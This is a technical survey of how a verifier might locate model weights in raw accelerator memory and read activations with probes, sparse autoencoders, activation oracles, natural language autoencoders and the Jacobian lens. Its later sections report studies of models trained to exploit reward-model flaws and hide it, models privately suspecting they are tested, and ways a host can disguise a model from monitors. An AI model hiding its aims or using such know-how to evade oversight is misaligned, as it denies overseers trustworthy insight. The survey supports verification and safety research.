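Inference engines such as vLLM keep the names, shapes and addresses of a model's matrices in the computer's main memory, and the accelerator's memory holds little besides the numbers in them. A verifier who has copied only the accelerator's memory must work out the names, shapes and addresses from those numbers. Security researchers have dealt with a similar problem since the early 2000s, because they also read memory without going through the software that filled it.

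### The semantic gap in ordinary computers

Chen and Noble's *When Virtual Is Better Than Real* (2001) proposed moving security services out of the operating system and into the layer beneath it, because operating systems are large and have more security holes than that layer. The lower layer has access to bytes but not to files and programs as such. This problem is called the "semantic gap", and the paper is the usual reference for the term. In 2003, Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum built an intrusion detector on the same idea and called the technique virtual machine introspection.

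A typical task is listing the running programs. Linux keeps a record of more than 50 fields for each program, and many of the fields are pointers, the addresses of other records. An investigator takes the record's layout from Linux's source code, finds the first record at a known address and follows the pointers from each record to the next. *SoK*, a 2014 survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues, cites a count of 29,488 core records of 231 types in one running copy of Linux. A new version of Linux, or even a different compiler, can move the fields, so tools that experts write by hand soon go out of date.

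Researchers therefore tried to produce the tools automatically. Virtuoso (2011) recorded a small program, such as one that lists processes, as it ran inside a trusted copy of the operating system. It then turned the recorded instructions into a tool that did the same job from outside. Fu and Lin write in *Space Traveling across VM* that Virtuoso largely narrowed the gap but could not fully automate the work. Their own system aimed to do so.

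Jain and colleagues argue that the semantic gap had become two problems, the engineering challenge of reading a system's records when they are correct and the security challenge of reading records that someone may have falsified. They found that all existing solutions relied on the operating system being uncompromised, although many of the tools were meant to catch intruders who had taken control of it. Such an intruder can unlink a program's record from the operating system's list of processes, and a tool that follows the list will miss it. Scanning all of memory for anything shaped like a process record can find the hidden one, but produces some false alarms.

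A verifier faces the security challenge whenever it uses the host's own records to find the model, because the host can falsify them. Jain and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which researchers changed the fields of a record one at a time, noted which changes crashed the system, and based their search on those fields, which an intruder can't falsify without risking a crash. In a running model, the weights are the closest equivalent, because the accelerator needs the right numbers at the addresses it reads even if the host renames every layer in its records.

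### How much a known layout helps

Software can also learn from examples to recognise records. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer, 2025) tested this on OpenSSH, a common program for secure remote connections. The classifiers had to find the program's encryption keys, at most six, in a copy of its memory.

The best version used the way OpenSSH organises its memory. It mapped which blocks pointed to which others, and described each block by its size, its pointers and its place in the block that pointed to it. It was 99.98% accurate, but the researchers point out that accuracy is misleading here because keys are so rare. A program that never reported a key would have been 99.64% accurate on the same data. The classifier found 98.1% of the keys, and 98.8% of its reports were correct. Another version, trained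 on raw 128-byte pieces of memory with no information about the layout, was 99.89% accurate but missed one key in seven.

Fellicious and colleagues then looked for operating-system records in complete copies of a machine's memory. The classifier found 89.5% of the relevant pointers in 50 copies not used to train it, and 95.2% of its reports were correct. This test relied on a file describing the layout of the operating system's records. The researchers warn that their best classifier might fail on a new version of OpenSSH with different structures until they retrained it.

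### AI Psychiatry

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) applies these methods to neural networks. It presents AiP, a tool for investigators examining a model after something has gone wrong. In one example, a self-driving car misreads a sign and crashes. If the car's model has kept learning on the road, the manufacturer's stored copy no longer matches the model that made the mistake.

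AiP starts with a copy of main memory and a copy of the accelerator's memory taken immediately afterwards. It finds the Python program that runs the model and searches the list of objects tracked by Python's garbage collector for one that resembles a model. This object gives the names and shapes of the layers. AiP then searches main memory for records of arrays with those names and shapes. For the first layer of one image classifier, it found three candidates and rejected two because their addresses did not point to accelerator memory in use. It read the weights from the third candidate's address.

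The researchers tested AiP on four kinds of image classifier and on an LSTM (an older type of text network) that classified film reviews. They ran each model under three versions of PyTorch and three of TensorFlow, the two most popular frameworks for building neural networks. AiP recovered every weight in all 30 cases, and each rebuilt model had exactly the same test accuracy as the original.

Recovery took 74 seconds to 11 minutes with PyTorch and 17 minutes to 6 hours with TensorFlow. TensorFlow's records are more loosely linked, so AiP had to search longer and discard up to 849 invalid records. Model size had little effect on recovery time. Under one version of TensorFlow, a network with 2.8 million weights took slightly longer than one with 94.6 million.

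The recovered weights also allowed a better safety test. The researchers planted backdoors in image classifiers that were still learning, then ran a white-box test on the recovered models and a black-box test on the originals. The white-box test identified the affected class in every poisoned model, but it also wrongly flagged another class four times. The black-box test found none of the backdoors and took about 30 times as long, not counting the time needed to recover the models.

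The recovery depended on records in main memory. Oygenblik and colleagues found that the accelerator held only long runs of numbers, and concluded that without those records nobody could tell where one array ended and the next began. They also assumed that the model ran on a common framework that nobody had disguised. AiP solves what Jain and colleagues call the engineering challenge, but if a host's records led to a harmless second model, AiP would presumably recover that one. The largest network in the tests was about 1/750 the size of Llama 3.1 70B and sat on a single accelerator.

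### From image classifiers to Llama

Several of the same researchers have since extended the approach to language models in *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026). They recover a model's Python code as well as its weights, because an investigator can't run a customised model from its weights alone. Their tool, Zen, compares the model's structure and code with a library of seven known models, picks the closest and identifies what the developer changed.

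Zen's evaluation covered 21 models, including Llama 2 with 6.7 billion weights, Llama 3 with 8 billion and three versions of the much smaller nanoGPT. Zen identified the right base model every time and produced a working copy of each of the 21. But seven of them were in the library, and the other 14 descended from models in it. The test therefore doesn't show how Zen would perform on a model unrelated to any in the library, and a closed model that a company built itself is likely to be unrelated.

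The scores also show how much Zen depends on code. Zen ignores the values of the weights and scores structural similarity and code similarity separately, each up to a maximum of 1. The structural similarity of Llama 3 to Llama 2 was 0.99. Both have 291 arrays of weights, which fits nine arrays in each of 32 layers and three outside the layers. But a nanoGPT with small added matrices was structurally closer to an image classifier (0.58) than to the original nanoGPT (0.55). Its code was more similar to the original's (0.61) than to the classifier's (0.10), which put it in the right family. A verifier who can read only accelerator memory would not have the Python code, which is in main memory.

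Both prototypes also need a Python framework. Developers sometimes compile a network into a stand-alone program instead, particularly for small devices. In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues analyse such a program while it runs, and report reverse-engineering a network that had been compiled with a closed-source compiler.

### Working from the numbers alone

If a host lets a verifier read the memory of the four H100s that run Llama 3.1 70B but keeps main memory closed, AiP and Zen would have nothing to start from. The verifier would have to find the model by looking for regularities in the numbers, and the model's published design suggests which ones to look for. Neither study tested this approach, so the chances of success at each step are uncertain.

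The verifier can begin by copying a chip's memory twice and comparing the copies. The 35 GB of weights will be identical in both, while the active parts of the key-value cache will differ. The copies must be more than a few seconds apart, or most of the cache will look as constant as the weights. With 32 conversations in progress, each chip writes about 175 MB of new cache entries a second, so it would need nearly four minutes to fill a 40 GB cache area once. Some cache entries may stay constant for days, such as those for a hidden instruction that opens every conversation. A chip that holds several models has several sets of constant numbers, possibly side by side.

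The next clue is the number format. Llama's weights are in bfloat16, a 2-byte format with one bit for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the remaining digits. Every positive number from 1/128 up to 1/32 has the leading byte 60, and its negative has 188. If the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 92% of the leading bytes take one of only six values. The other byte of each number looks almost random. Text and program code don't normally alternate between predictable and random-looking bytes in this way.

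Quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits, removes the pattern. With 4-bit weights, each byte holds two weights, and the memory can look nearly as random as encrypted data. The verifier would also have to find the scale factors, often one for every 128 weights, that turn the small stored whole numbers back into weights. Knowing the host's inference engine would help a great deal, because each engine supports a limited number of formats.

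The verifier then has to cut the numbers into matrices. If the engine splits every layer evenly over the four chips and joins related matrices, as vLLM does, each chip holds these arrays for each layer:

| Array | Shape on one chip | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values, joined | 2,560 × 8,192 | 40 MiB |
| Attention output | 8,192 × 2,048 | 32 MiB |
| Two matrices that expand the vector, joined | 14,336 × 8,192 | 224 MiB |
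| Matrix that shrinks it again | 8,192 × 7,168 | 112 MiB |
| Two vectors used in rescaling | 8,192 each | 16 KiB each |

Together they take about 408 MiB, and the same set occurs 80 times. Oygenblik and colleagues thought it impossible to find the borders between arrays from accelerator memory alone. It may be possible in a large transformer, because different kinds of matrix often have weights of different typical magnitudes, and a border between two such matrices would appear as a sudden change in magnitude. Seeing the same pattern of changes in all 80 layers would help confirm the borders.

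Even after finding an array's borders, the verifier still has to work out its shape. A 32 MiB array of two-byte numbers has 16,777,216 entries, which could be arranged as 8,192 × 2,048 or 4,096 × 4,096. Some columns of a matrix tend to have larger weights than others in every row, so the pattern of magnitudes repeats once per row. The verifier can find the row length by comparing the array with shifted copies of itself and looking for the shift at which the magnitudes match best. This fails if the engine has rearranged the weights into small tiles to suit the chip, because the rows are then no longer contiguous in memory.

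Some facts about the architecture, such as the number and size of the key and value heads, can't be worked out from the shapes. The attention output takes in 2,048 numbers, so 2,048 of the 2,560 joined rows must belong to queries, and 256 each to keys and values. Each set of 256 could be two heads of 128, as in Llama, or four heads of 64.

The verifier also has to work out the order of the layers. There are about 7 × 10¹¹⁸ ways to arrange 80 layers, so it can't try them all. Engines often load the layers in sequence, which makes the order of addresses a good first guess. A log of program launches would be better evidence, because the commands can contain the addresses of the matrices in the order the chip uses them. But if the engine has recorded a whole step and replays it as one unit, those addresses may cross the bus only once, when the engine starts. The verifier can also test an order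 by running the reconstructed model on ordinary text and checking how well it predicts the next word. Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle may make the predictions only slightly worse, so the verifier would have to compare them closely.

The rescaling vectors help join the pieces from the four chips. Engines that split the matrices usually give every chip a full copy of these 16 KiB vectors, so if a vector on one chip is identical to a vector on another, the matrices that go with them probably belong to the same layer. Within a layer, the order of the chips doesn't matter, because their partial results are added together and the order of addition affects only rounding. The order does matter for the token table and the output scores, which the engine usually splits by vocabulary. A host could instead put layers 1 to 20 on the first chip, 21 to 40 on the second and so on. Each matrix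 would then be whole, but the chips would share no vectors that link them.

### The scattered cache

An engine like vLLM splits a conversation's key-value cache across whichever memory blocks are free. Each block commonly holds the cache for 16 tokens, and a small table lists each conversation's blocks in order.

In the running example, one block takes 16 KiB per layer on each chip. A conversation of 9,000 tokens fills 563 blocks in each of 80 layers, or about 45,000 separate pieces on one chip. The table that gives their order takes only about 2 KB. Without this table, the verifier has a cache area with room for some 30,000 blocks, which hold parts of current conversations, openings shared by several conversations, and leftovers from finished ones.

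A verifier who has the weights may not need the table. In the first layer, a token's values depend only on the token itself, because attention has not yet added information from other tokens. The verifier can calculate these values for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary and compare them with each cache entry to identify its token. The first-layer keys also depend on the token's position in the text, so they reveal the position. The verifier would get 16-token fragments with their positions, and could piece them together by position and meaning.

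This would supply the exact list of tokens that a replay needs, including any hidden instructions from the host. It would also give the verifier the private conversations of the host's customers, which gives the host a strong reason to refuse. If the weights are secret, the verifier can't make the comparison and needs the table.

### Known and unknown weights

If the verifier has Meta's published weights for Llama 3.1 70B and suspects that the 35 GB on each chip belongs to that model, its task is to search for the model instead of reconstructing it.

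The verifier cuts its own copy into pieces of 1,024 weights, calculates a short fingerprint of each piece and stores the fingerprints in an index. The index has about 69 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. The verifier then cuts the numbers from each chip into pieces of the same size, about 17 million per chip, and looks them up in the index. In the layout above, the split between the chips never cuts through a piece. Each match gives the layer, the matrix and the row, so the verifier also learns the order of the layers and how the host has divided them. Chance matches are very unlikely, because even a run of 16 ordinary bfloat16 weights (32 bytes) would practically never occur in two places by accident.

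The search also shows which parts of the model the host has changed. If someone has altered one weight, only the piece containing it fails to match. This comparison covers all 80 layers, whereas the signature in a model's scores covers only the last one.

If the host has quantised the weights, no fingerprint will match. The verifier can apply the usual quantisation methods to its own copy and search again. It can also unpack the host's numbers and look for rows that are similar rather than identical. The correlation between two unrelated rows of 8,192 weights is typically within about 0.01 of zero, while the correlation between a row and its 8-bit version is close to 1. The same comparison would recognise a Llama model that the host had lightly retrained. Some quantisation methods rotate a model's vectors first, which leaves the model's answers almost unchanged but stops a direct comparison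 of rows from working.

For a closed model, the verifier has no copy to compare with and must go through every step from the number format to the order of the layers. A mistake in one step causes errors in the next; for example, a wrong row length produces wrong matrices. The verifier can check the result by running the reconstructed model and comparing its answers with the host's. If the answers differ, the verifier still has to find which step went wrong.

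A tool that reads the model from raw memory also has to supply the parts that are not among the weights. The nonlinear function in the feed-forward block is code, and the list that maps tokens to rows of the token table is usually in main memory. Zen recovers this kind of code, but only with access to main memory.

The two tasks also differ in what the host gives up. A verifier that finds Llama in memory learns that the host uses a model anyone can download, while one that reconstructs a closed model obtains a copy of the developer's weights. A developer who refuses to hand over its weights has the same reason to refuse a memory reader that could obtain them.

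### Weights in use and in transit

A match shows that a model is in memory, but a different model may be producing the answers. Llama leaves about 45 GB free on each 80 GB chip, enough for a second model of the same size and a small cache. To rule this out, the verifier would have to account for the rest of the memory and find out which addresses the chip reads at each step. Baker and colleagues list this kind of check among the open problems. They write that even with trusted system software and access to memory and kernels, a verifier still needs a way to confirm the location of models and data that someone may have disguised.

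Data that enters or leaves a cluster of machines is just as ambiguous to a monitor. Incoming data may be training text, users' prompts or the weights of a model from elsewhere. Outgoing data may be a newly trained model, answers, logs or a backup. Baker and colleagues also consider it an open problem to confirm from the traffic between accelerators that a cluster did only the work its operator declared.

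Traffic patterns can help to identify weights. When a host starts several copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each group of chips receives the same 141 GB, whereas training text is usually split so that the machines receive different examples. Traffic may also reveal reinforcement learning, which is hard to recognise from power readings. The machines that generate answers for training need new weights after the optimiser has changed them, so they would repeatedly receive transfers of the same size with slightly different contents. A machine that only serves customers doesn't need a new 141 GB every few minutes. But a host that sends only the changes, or trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, would produce much smaller transfers that are easy to mistake for ordinary data.

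## Interpreting activations without the developer's documentation

A verifier that can read the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B after layer 40, and knows which token each vector belongs to, has 8,192 numbers per token. Even the developer has no list of what these numbers mean, so the verifier has to work that out with its own tools. These tools differ mainly in how much of the model they require.

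### Probes and features

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w · h

Here h is the activation, w is the probe's direction and s is the score. A high score means the property is probably present. To find w, the verifier needs labelled texts, such as reviews marked positive or negative. The simplest choice of w is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The Fisher discriminant also accounts for variation within each group. Suppose the averages differ by (1, 1), but within each group the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. If the two numbers vary independently, dividing each difference by the corresponding variance gives (1/9, 1). This direction puts most of the weight on the second number, which varies less, and so separates the groups better.

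A probe that detects a property well may reveal little about what drives the model's behaviour, because it can rely on something that merely accompanies the property. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They used each direction to detect truthfulness or sentiment, and also added it to the activations to push the model towards the concept. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that pushed best were closer to the difference in average activations than the ones that detected best.

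A probe also detects only the property its labels mark, whereas a sparse autoencoder can be trained without choosing a property in advance. This network learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The list can be longer than the activation. A common hypothesis, summarised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that this works because models store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Training requires a very large number of activations, but no labels or access to the model's weights. A person or another language model then has to name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest, so the verifier needs the texts as well as the activations. Tlaie and Farrell list sparse autoencoders among the methods an evaluator could use with information from single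 layers only.

Newer tools turn an activation into words. An activation oracle answers questions about it, a natural language autoencoder describes it, and the Jacobian lens lists the words it makes the model more likely to say. These tools require much more of the model:

| Tool | Labelled inputs | Activations | Weights of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | yes, often a thousand or more | one per example | no |
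| Sparse autoencoder | no, but naming the features takes the texts | very many | no |
| Activation oracle | mostly questions with known answers | about a million training examples | a copy to train |
| Natural language autoencoder | no, apart from text summaries at the start | very many | two copies to train |
| Jacobian lens | no | those from about 1,000 prompts | yes, to calculate how changes spread through the layers |

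For every tool in the table, someone also has to run the model on text the verifier knows.

### Why a rotated model needs a rotated probe

A verifier could avoid training a probe by using one that someone else had published for Llama. The probe works only if the host's copy of the model uses the same coordinates, and a host can change the coordinates without changing any of the model's answers.

Write E(t) for the vector that the token table gives for token t. Let A stand for the matrices with which a block reads the residual stream, B for the matrix with which it writes to it, and f for everything in between. With W as the last matrix and y as the scores, the model computes:

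x = E(t)

x ← x + B f(A norm(x)), once for each attention or feed-forward block

y = W norm(x)

In Llama, norm divides the vector by its typical size and then multiplies each number by a learned gain. The gains would interfere with a rotation, but the host can first multiply them into the columns of A and W. This doesn't change the results, and norm then only divides the vector by its typical size.

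An orthogonal matrix Q turns every vector without changing its length (it may also mirror it), and its transpose Qᵀ turns the vector back. The host replaces E(t) with Q E(t), A with A Qᵀ, B with Q B, and W with W Qᵀ. The residual stream now starts as Qx instead of x. Since its length is the same, norm(Qx) equals Q norm(x), and the block reads:

A Qᵀ Q norm(x) = A norm(x)

These are the same numbers as before, so f gives the same results, and the block adds Q times what it used to add. The residual stream is therefore Q times the original one after every layer. The final scores are W Qᵀ Q norm(x), which equals W norm(x). They match the original scores apart from rounding, so nobody who sees only the scores can tell that anything has changed. The queries, keys and values also stay the same, so this rotation doesn't affect the key-value cache, although a host can rotate parts of the cache separately.

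If a rotation Q changes the activation h to Qh, the probe w has to change to Qw to give the same score, because (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h. For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the score is 3. A quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a), so the activation becomes (−4, 3) and the original probe gives −4. The rotated probe, (0, 1), gives 3.

A verifier could find the angle of a two-dimensional rotation by trial and error, but a rotation at a width of 8,192 has about 33.6 million free parameters (8,192 × 8,191 / 2). After a random rotation, the old probe would be almost unrelated to the correct one, and its readings would be little better than noise.

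A host may rotate a model's vectors simply to store them in fewer bits. A few numbers in the residual stream are usually far larger than the rest, and a 4-bit format that covers the large ones rounds many of the smaller ones to zero. Rotating the vector (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (5.7, 5.7), which is easier to store in few bits. QuaRot and SpinQuant, two quantisation methods from 2024, rotate a model's vectors for this purpose. A verifier may therefore face unfamiliar coordinates even if the host is not trying to hide anything.

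Rotating the coordinate system doesn't change the lengths of activation vectors or the angles between them. Even in unknown coordinates, a verifier can therefore tell that two prompts put the model into similar states, or that one conversation is unlike all the others, but not what the similarity or difference consists of.

### Fitting the rotation

If the host runs a model with published weights, the verifier can find Q by comparing activations. It runs a text on its own reference copy and has the host's machine process the same text. Each token gives a pair of vectors, h from the copy and k from the host. The verifier then looks for the orthogonal matrix that brings the pairs closest together:

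minimise Σ |k − Q h|²

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. The verifier puts the host's vectors side by side in a matrix K and its own in a matrix H, computes the singular value decomposition K Hᵀ = U S Vᵀ, and takes Q = U Vᵀ. In the example above, one pair, (3, 4) and (−4, 3), is enough to find the quarter turn if mirror images are excluded. At Llama's width, the verifier needs roughly as many independent pairs as there are dimensions, so a text of about 10,000 tokens is close to the minimum. The verifier would want several times more tokens, because rounding obscures the directions in which activations vary little.

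The verifier can first check whether any such rotation exists by comparing dot products. One hundred tokens give 4,950 pairs of vectors on each side, and the dot product of each pair from the host must match that of the corresponding pair from the copy. If they differ by more than rounding and quantisation can explain, either the host is running a different model or the two models received different tokens.

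This approach still depends on the host, because the verifier needs a working reader, the layer and token of each vector, and the complete input, including hidden instructions. The verifier can send its text from an ordinary customer account, but then has to find its own activations among those of other users. A verifier that can read the host's weights can find Q more easily, because the host's token table is the published table rotated by Q. Each of the table's 128,256 rows pairs with a row of the published one, so the verifier can calculate Q without running anything. It can then multiply each activation by Qᵀ and use every tool published for that model.

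A closed model has no reference copy, but the verifier can send its own labelled texts, read the resulting activations and train new probes directly in the host's coordinates. As with the vectors recovered from a model's scores, it doesn't need to know the original coordinates. The method of Sadeghi and Becker, for example, would give exactly Qw. The host must let the verifier read activations at the same layer over a long series of prompts, and the verifier must repeat the work if the host changes the weights or the rotation.

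Labels are harder to get. Sadeghi and Becker could use 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive, because someone had already labeled them. No one has a similar collection of prompts on which a closed model is known to pursue a hidden aim. A verifier can write prompts that tell the model to lie, but a probe trained on them may detect the instruction rather than lying in general.

### Borrowing a probe from another model

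A verifier without labels for the host's model may have a good probe for a different one. The two models can have different widths, so a rotation cannot connect them. Sadeghi and Becker instead fit a general linear map on neutral text, with no labels for the concept. If a matrix M turns the activations of model B into approximations of model A's, a probe w for model A gives

w · h(A) ≈ w · (M h(B) + b) = (Mᵀ w) · h(B) + constant

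The probe for model B is therefore Mᵀw. The constant doesn't affect which texts score higher. For a pure rotation, M is Qᵀ, so the probe is Qw, as before.

They tested this between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, which come from three different companies. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a text with the property above one without it, where guessing gives 50%. The borrowed probes kept 81–91% of the target model's performance above chance, so if a model's own probe scored 90%, a borrowed one would score about 82–86%. Directions for steering a model lost more than probes did in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set beforehand.

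How well a direction transfers between models can depend heavily on the concept. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved directions that control the language of an answer from a 2-billion-weight Gemma model to one with 9 billion. The transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between. Sadeghi and Becker point out that a borrowed direction works only as far as both models encode the concept along directions that the map connects. Any capable language model is likely to represent truthfulness and sentiment, but a hidden aim that exists only in the host's model would have no counterpart to borrow from.

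Other research suggests ways to fit such a map with less cooperation. *PRISM* (2026) uses only harmless inputs to transfer directions from a small model to a larger one of the same family, so a verifier using its method would not have to send the host suspicious prompts. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) trains a hallucination probe on one model, maps another model's activations into the first model's space, and applies the probe to the mapped activations.

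| Approach | Models it suits | What the verifier needs from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Fit Q from paired activations | published weights | labelled readings and the exact tokens |
| Fit Q from the token table | published weights | a reading of the host's weights |
| Train new probes | any | labelled readings for many prompts of the verifier's choice |
| Borrow a probe from another model | any | labelled readings for neutral text |

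### Tools that put activations into words

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of four models to answer questions about the originals' activations. They add an activation to the copy's residual stream at a placeholder token in an early layer and ask a question such as whether the sentiment is positive. In about a million training examples, the copy had to answer questions about a hidden instruction, classify a text, or guess the words before or after it. Training took 10 GPU-hours on an H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B.

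The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. One set of models hints at a secret word but never says it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, a model follows instructions hidden in an encoded string. An oracle identified those instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. A method that needs no internal access did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

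An oracle usually produces an answer even when it has little evidence for one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating how far to trust that answer, using four oracles and the secret-word task. The most accurate was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. This works for a secret word, but nobody can list every aim a model might have.

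A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to calculate h from it. Training reduces the error

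|h − reconstruction|²

so the verbalizer does better the more its text conveys about h. The researchers measure success by the share of the variation between activations that the reconstruction captures. Their NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 60–80%. The verbalizer could in principle have met this goal with a private code, so the researchers had its descriptions paraphrased, reordered and translated into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the plain meaning of the words.

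NLAs take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 9,000-token conversation would take about 4.5 million. But Anthropic has published NLAs for some open models, and Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) page offers one for a 70-billion-weight Llama model, at layer 53, and one for Gemma 27B, at layer 41. A verifier that can read the right layer and has corrected for any rotation could use the published verbalizer if its host runs one of these models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw NLAs transfer well to retrained versions of the same model, although they did not study this carefully.

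The Jacobian lens is simpler. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change in a layer's activation would change the final residual stream, for the current token and those after it. They average the result over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer, and read an activation h with

W norm(J h)

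The result is a score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary. A simpler method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly, so it requires only the last matrix. But its results become hard to interpret in earlier layers. Both lenses work for a verifier who holds the host's rotated weights, because the rotation cancels out in the calculation and the result is still in ordinary words.

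Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" at several layers, although the word appeared nowhere in the output. To test whether what the lens detects affects what the model says, they also had the model think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped the lens direction for that item with the direction for another. The substitute rose into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

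The lens covers only a small part of the model's internal state. A few lens directions together never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variation. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the basic version of the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

### Who ran the models

Researchers have tested most of these tools on models that other organisations made. Sadeghi and Becker, at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, used models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Three of the four models with activation oracles were open models from the same companies, and the fourth was Claude Haiku 3.5, which Anthropic researchers handled. The detailed results for the Jacobian lens come from Claude models, though Neuronpedia offers the lens's readings for open models.

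But in all of these studies, the researchers could run the model themselves or worked with the company that made it. They knew the architecture, chose the inputs and read each activation from the layer they wanted. Nobody tested an interpreter on activations from an uncooperative host's memory, with uncertain labels and an unknown rotation. The published accuracy figures therefore leave out any errors made in accessing the memory, locating the activations or aligning them.

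The need for weights is the main obstacle for a closed model. The host could train an NLA itself and give the verifier only the descriptions, but then the verifier would have to trust the host's translation, and the host could train the verbalizer to leave out embarrassing topics. Tlaie and Farrell describe an intermediate form of access that lets evaluators run any process on a model without copying its parameters. With that access, the verifier could run its own training program on the host's machines to produce the NLA.

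### Evidence about aims and honesty

The most direct evidence that activation readings can expose a hidden aim comes from Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated investigator various tools and asked it to find the root cause of odd behaviour in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other Anthropic researchers had trained this version to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The investigator could find the cause without seeing any training data when it had an NLA and could talk to the model normally. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

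The details of this experiment matter to an outside verifier. The researchers needed the suspect model's weights, because they made the NLA from copies of the model, and they knew from earlier work which layer to read. The output of an NLA at a later layer mentioned some of the model's particular biases but never the reward model behind them.

NLAs have also produced evidence about beliefs that a model does not state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each answer in 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, and counted an answer as showing suspicion of a test if at least one NLA description did. More than 5% of answers met this criterion in 10 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. In a comparison set of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

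Nobody can check such a reading against what the model really believes, so the researchers changed the conditions instead. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic mostly reduced the readings, and adding a direction associated with being tested increased them. This is good evidence that the readings follow something relevant. But the readings aren't probabilities, as the researchers acknowledge, and the cut-off of one description in 50 is arbitrary. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, using 50 descriptions would wrongly flag about 5% of answers, and using 200 would wrongly flag about 18%.

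A model's dishonesty is harder to establish than its suspicion that it is being tested. In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They then used a method that traces causes through the network and found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A verifier with only the descriptions could easily have concluded that the model lied.

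Critics doubt that the descriptions are accurate enough for such distinctions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a scoring model can use them to pick out the true account of an activation. The scoring model picked the true account in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives were accounts of other activations, but only 56–64% of the time when they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims. Guessing would have given 50%. An account in which a model misleads a user may differ from an innocent one by a single claim.

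False details are common in NLA descriptions, and researchers disagree about whether training makes them more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. The two studies used different measures, so both may be right. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the claims more accurate by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training. When they did this for longer, the descriptions became vague.

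In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge. They collected examples of unexpected behaviour from models in ordinary use and edited the prompts to look for causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave AI agents the original conversation and asked them to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions for either model tested. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt to be edited, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

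Three of that study's four authors had also worked on the original NLA paper, so its results are hard to attribute to outsiders misusing the tool. But it tests only whether activations help predict the effect of an edit. The agents had the full conversation, and a strong language model can infer a lot from text. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) responds that activation methods can add to a model's written reasoning by identifying the internal representations through which a change takes effect, though it analyzes only one setting.

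Bazzani and Mossing found a case where activations helped. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone. A verifier with a capable model may therefore gain little from reading a weaker model's activations.

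The tools have done best on secrets and aims that researchers put into a model by retraining it, and worst on behaviour that arose by itself. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) note that results on retrained models can vary with how the researchers trained them, and that nobody knows how well these results carry over. A verifier looking for a real hidden aim would be studying behaviour that arose by itself, and would have no known answer to check the tool against.

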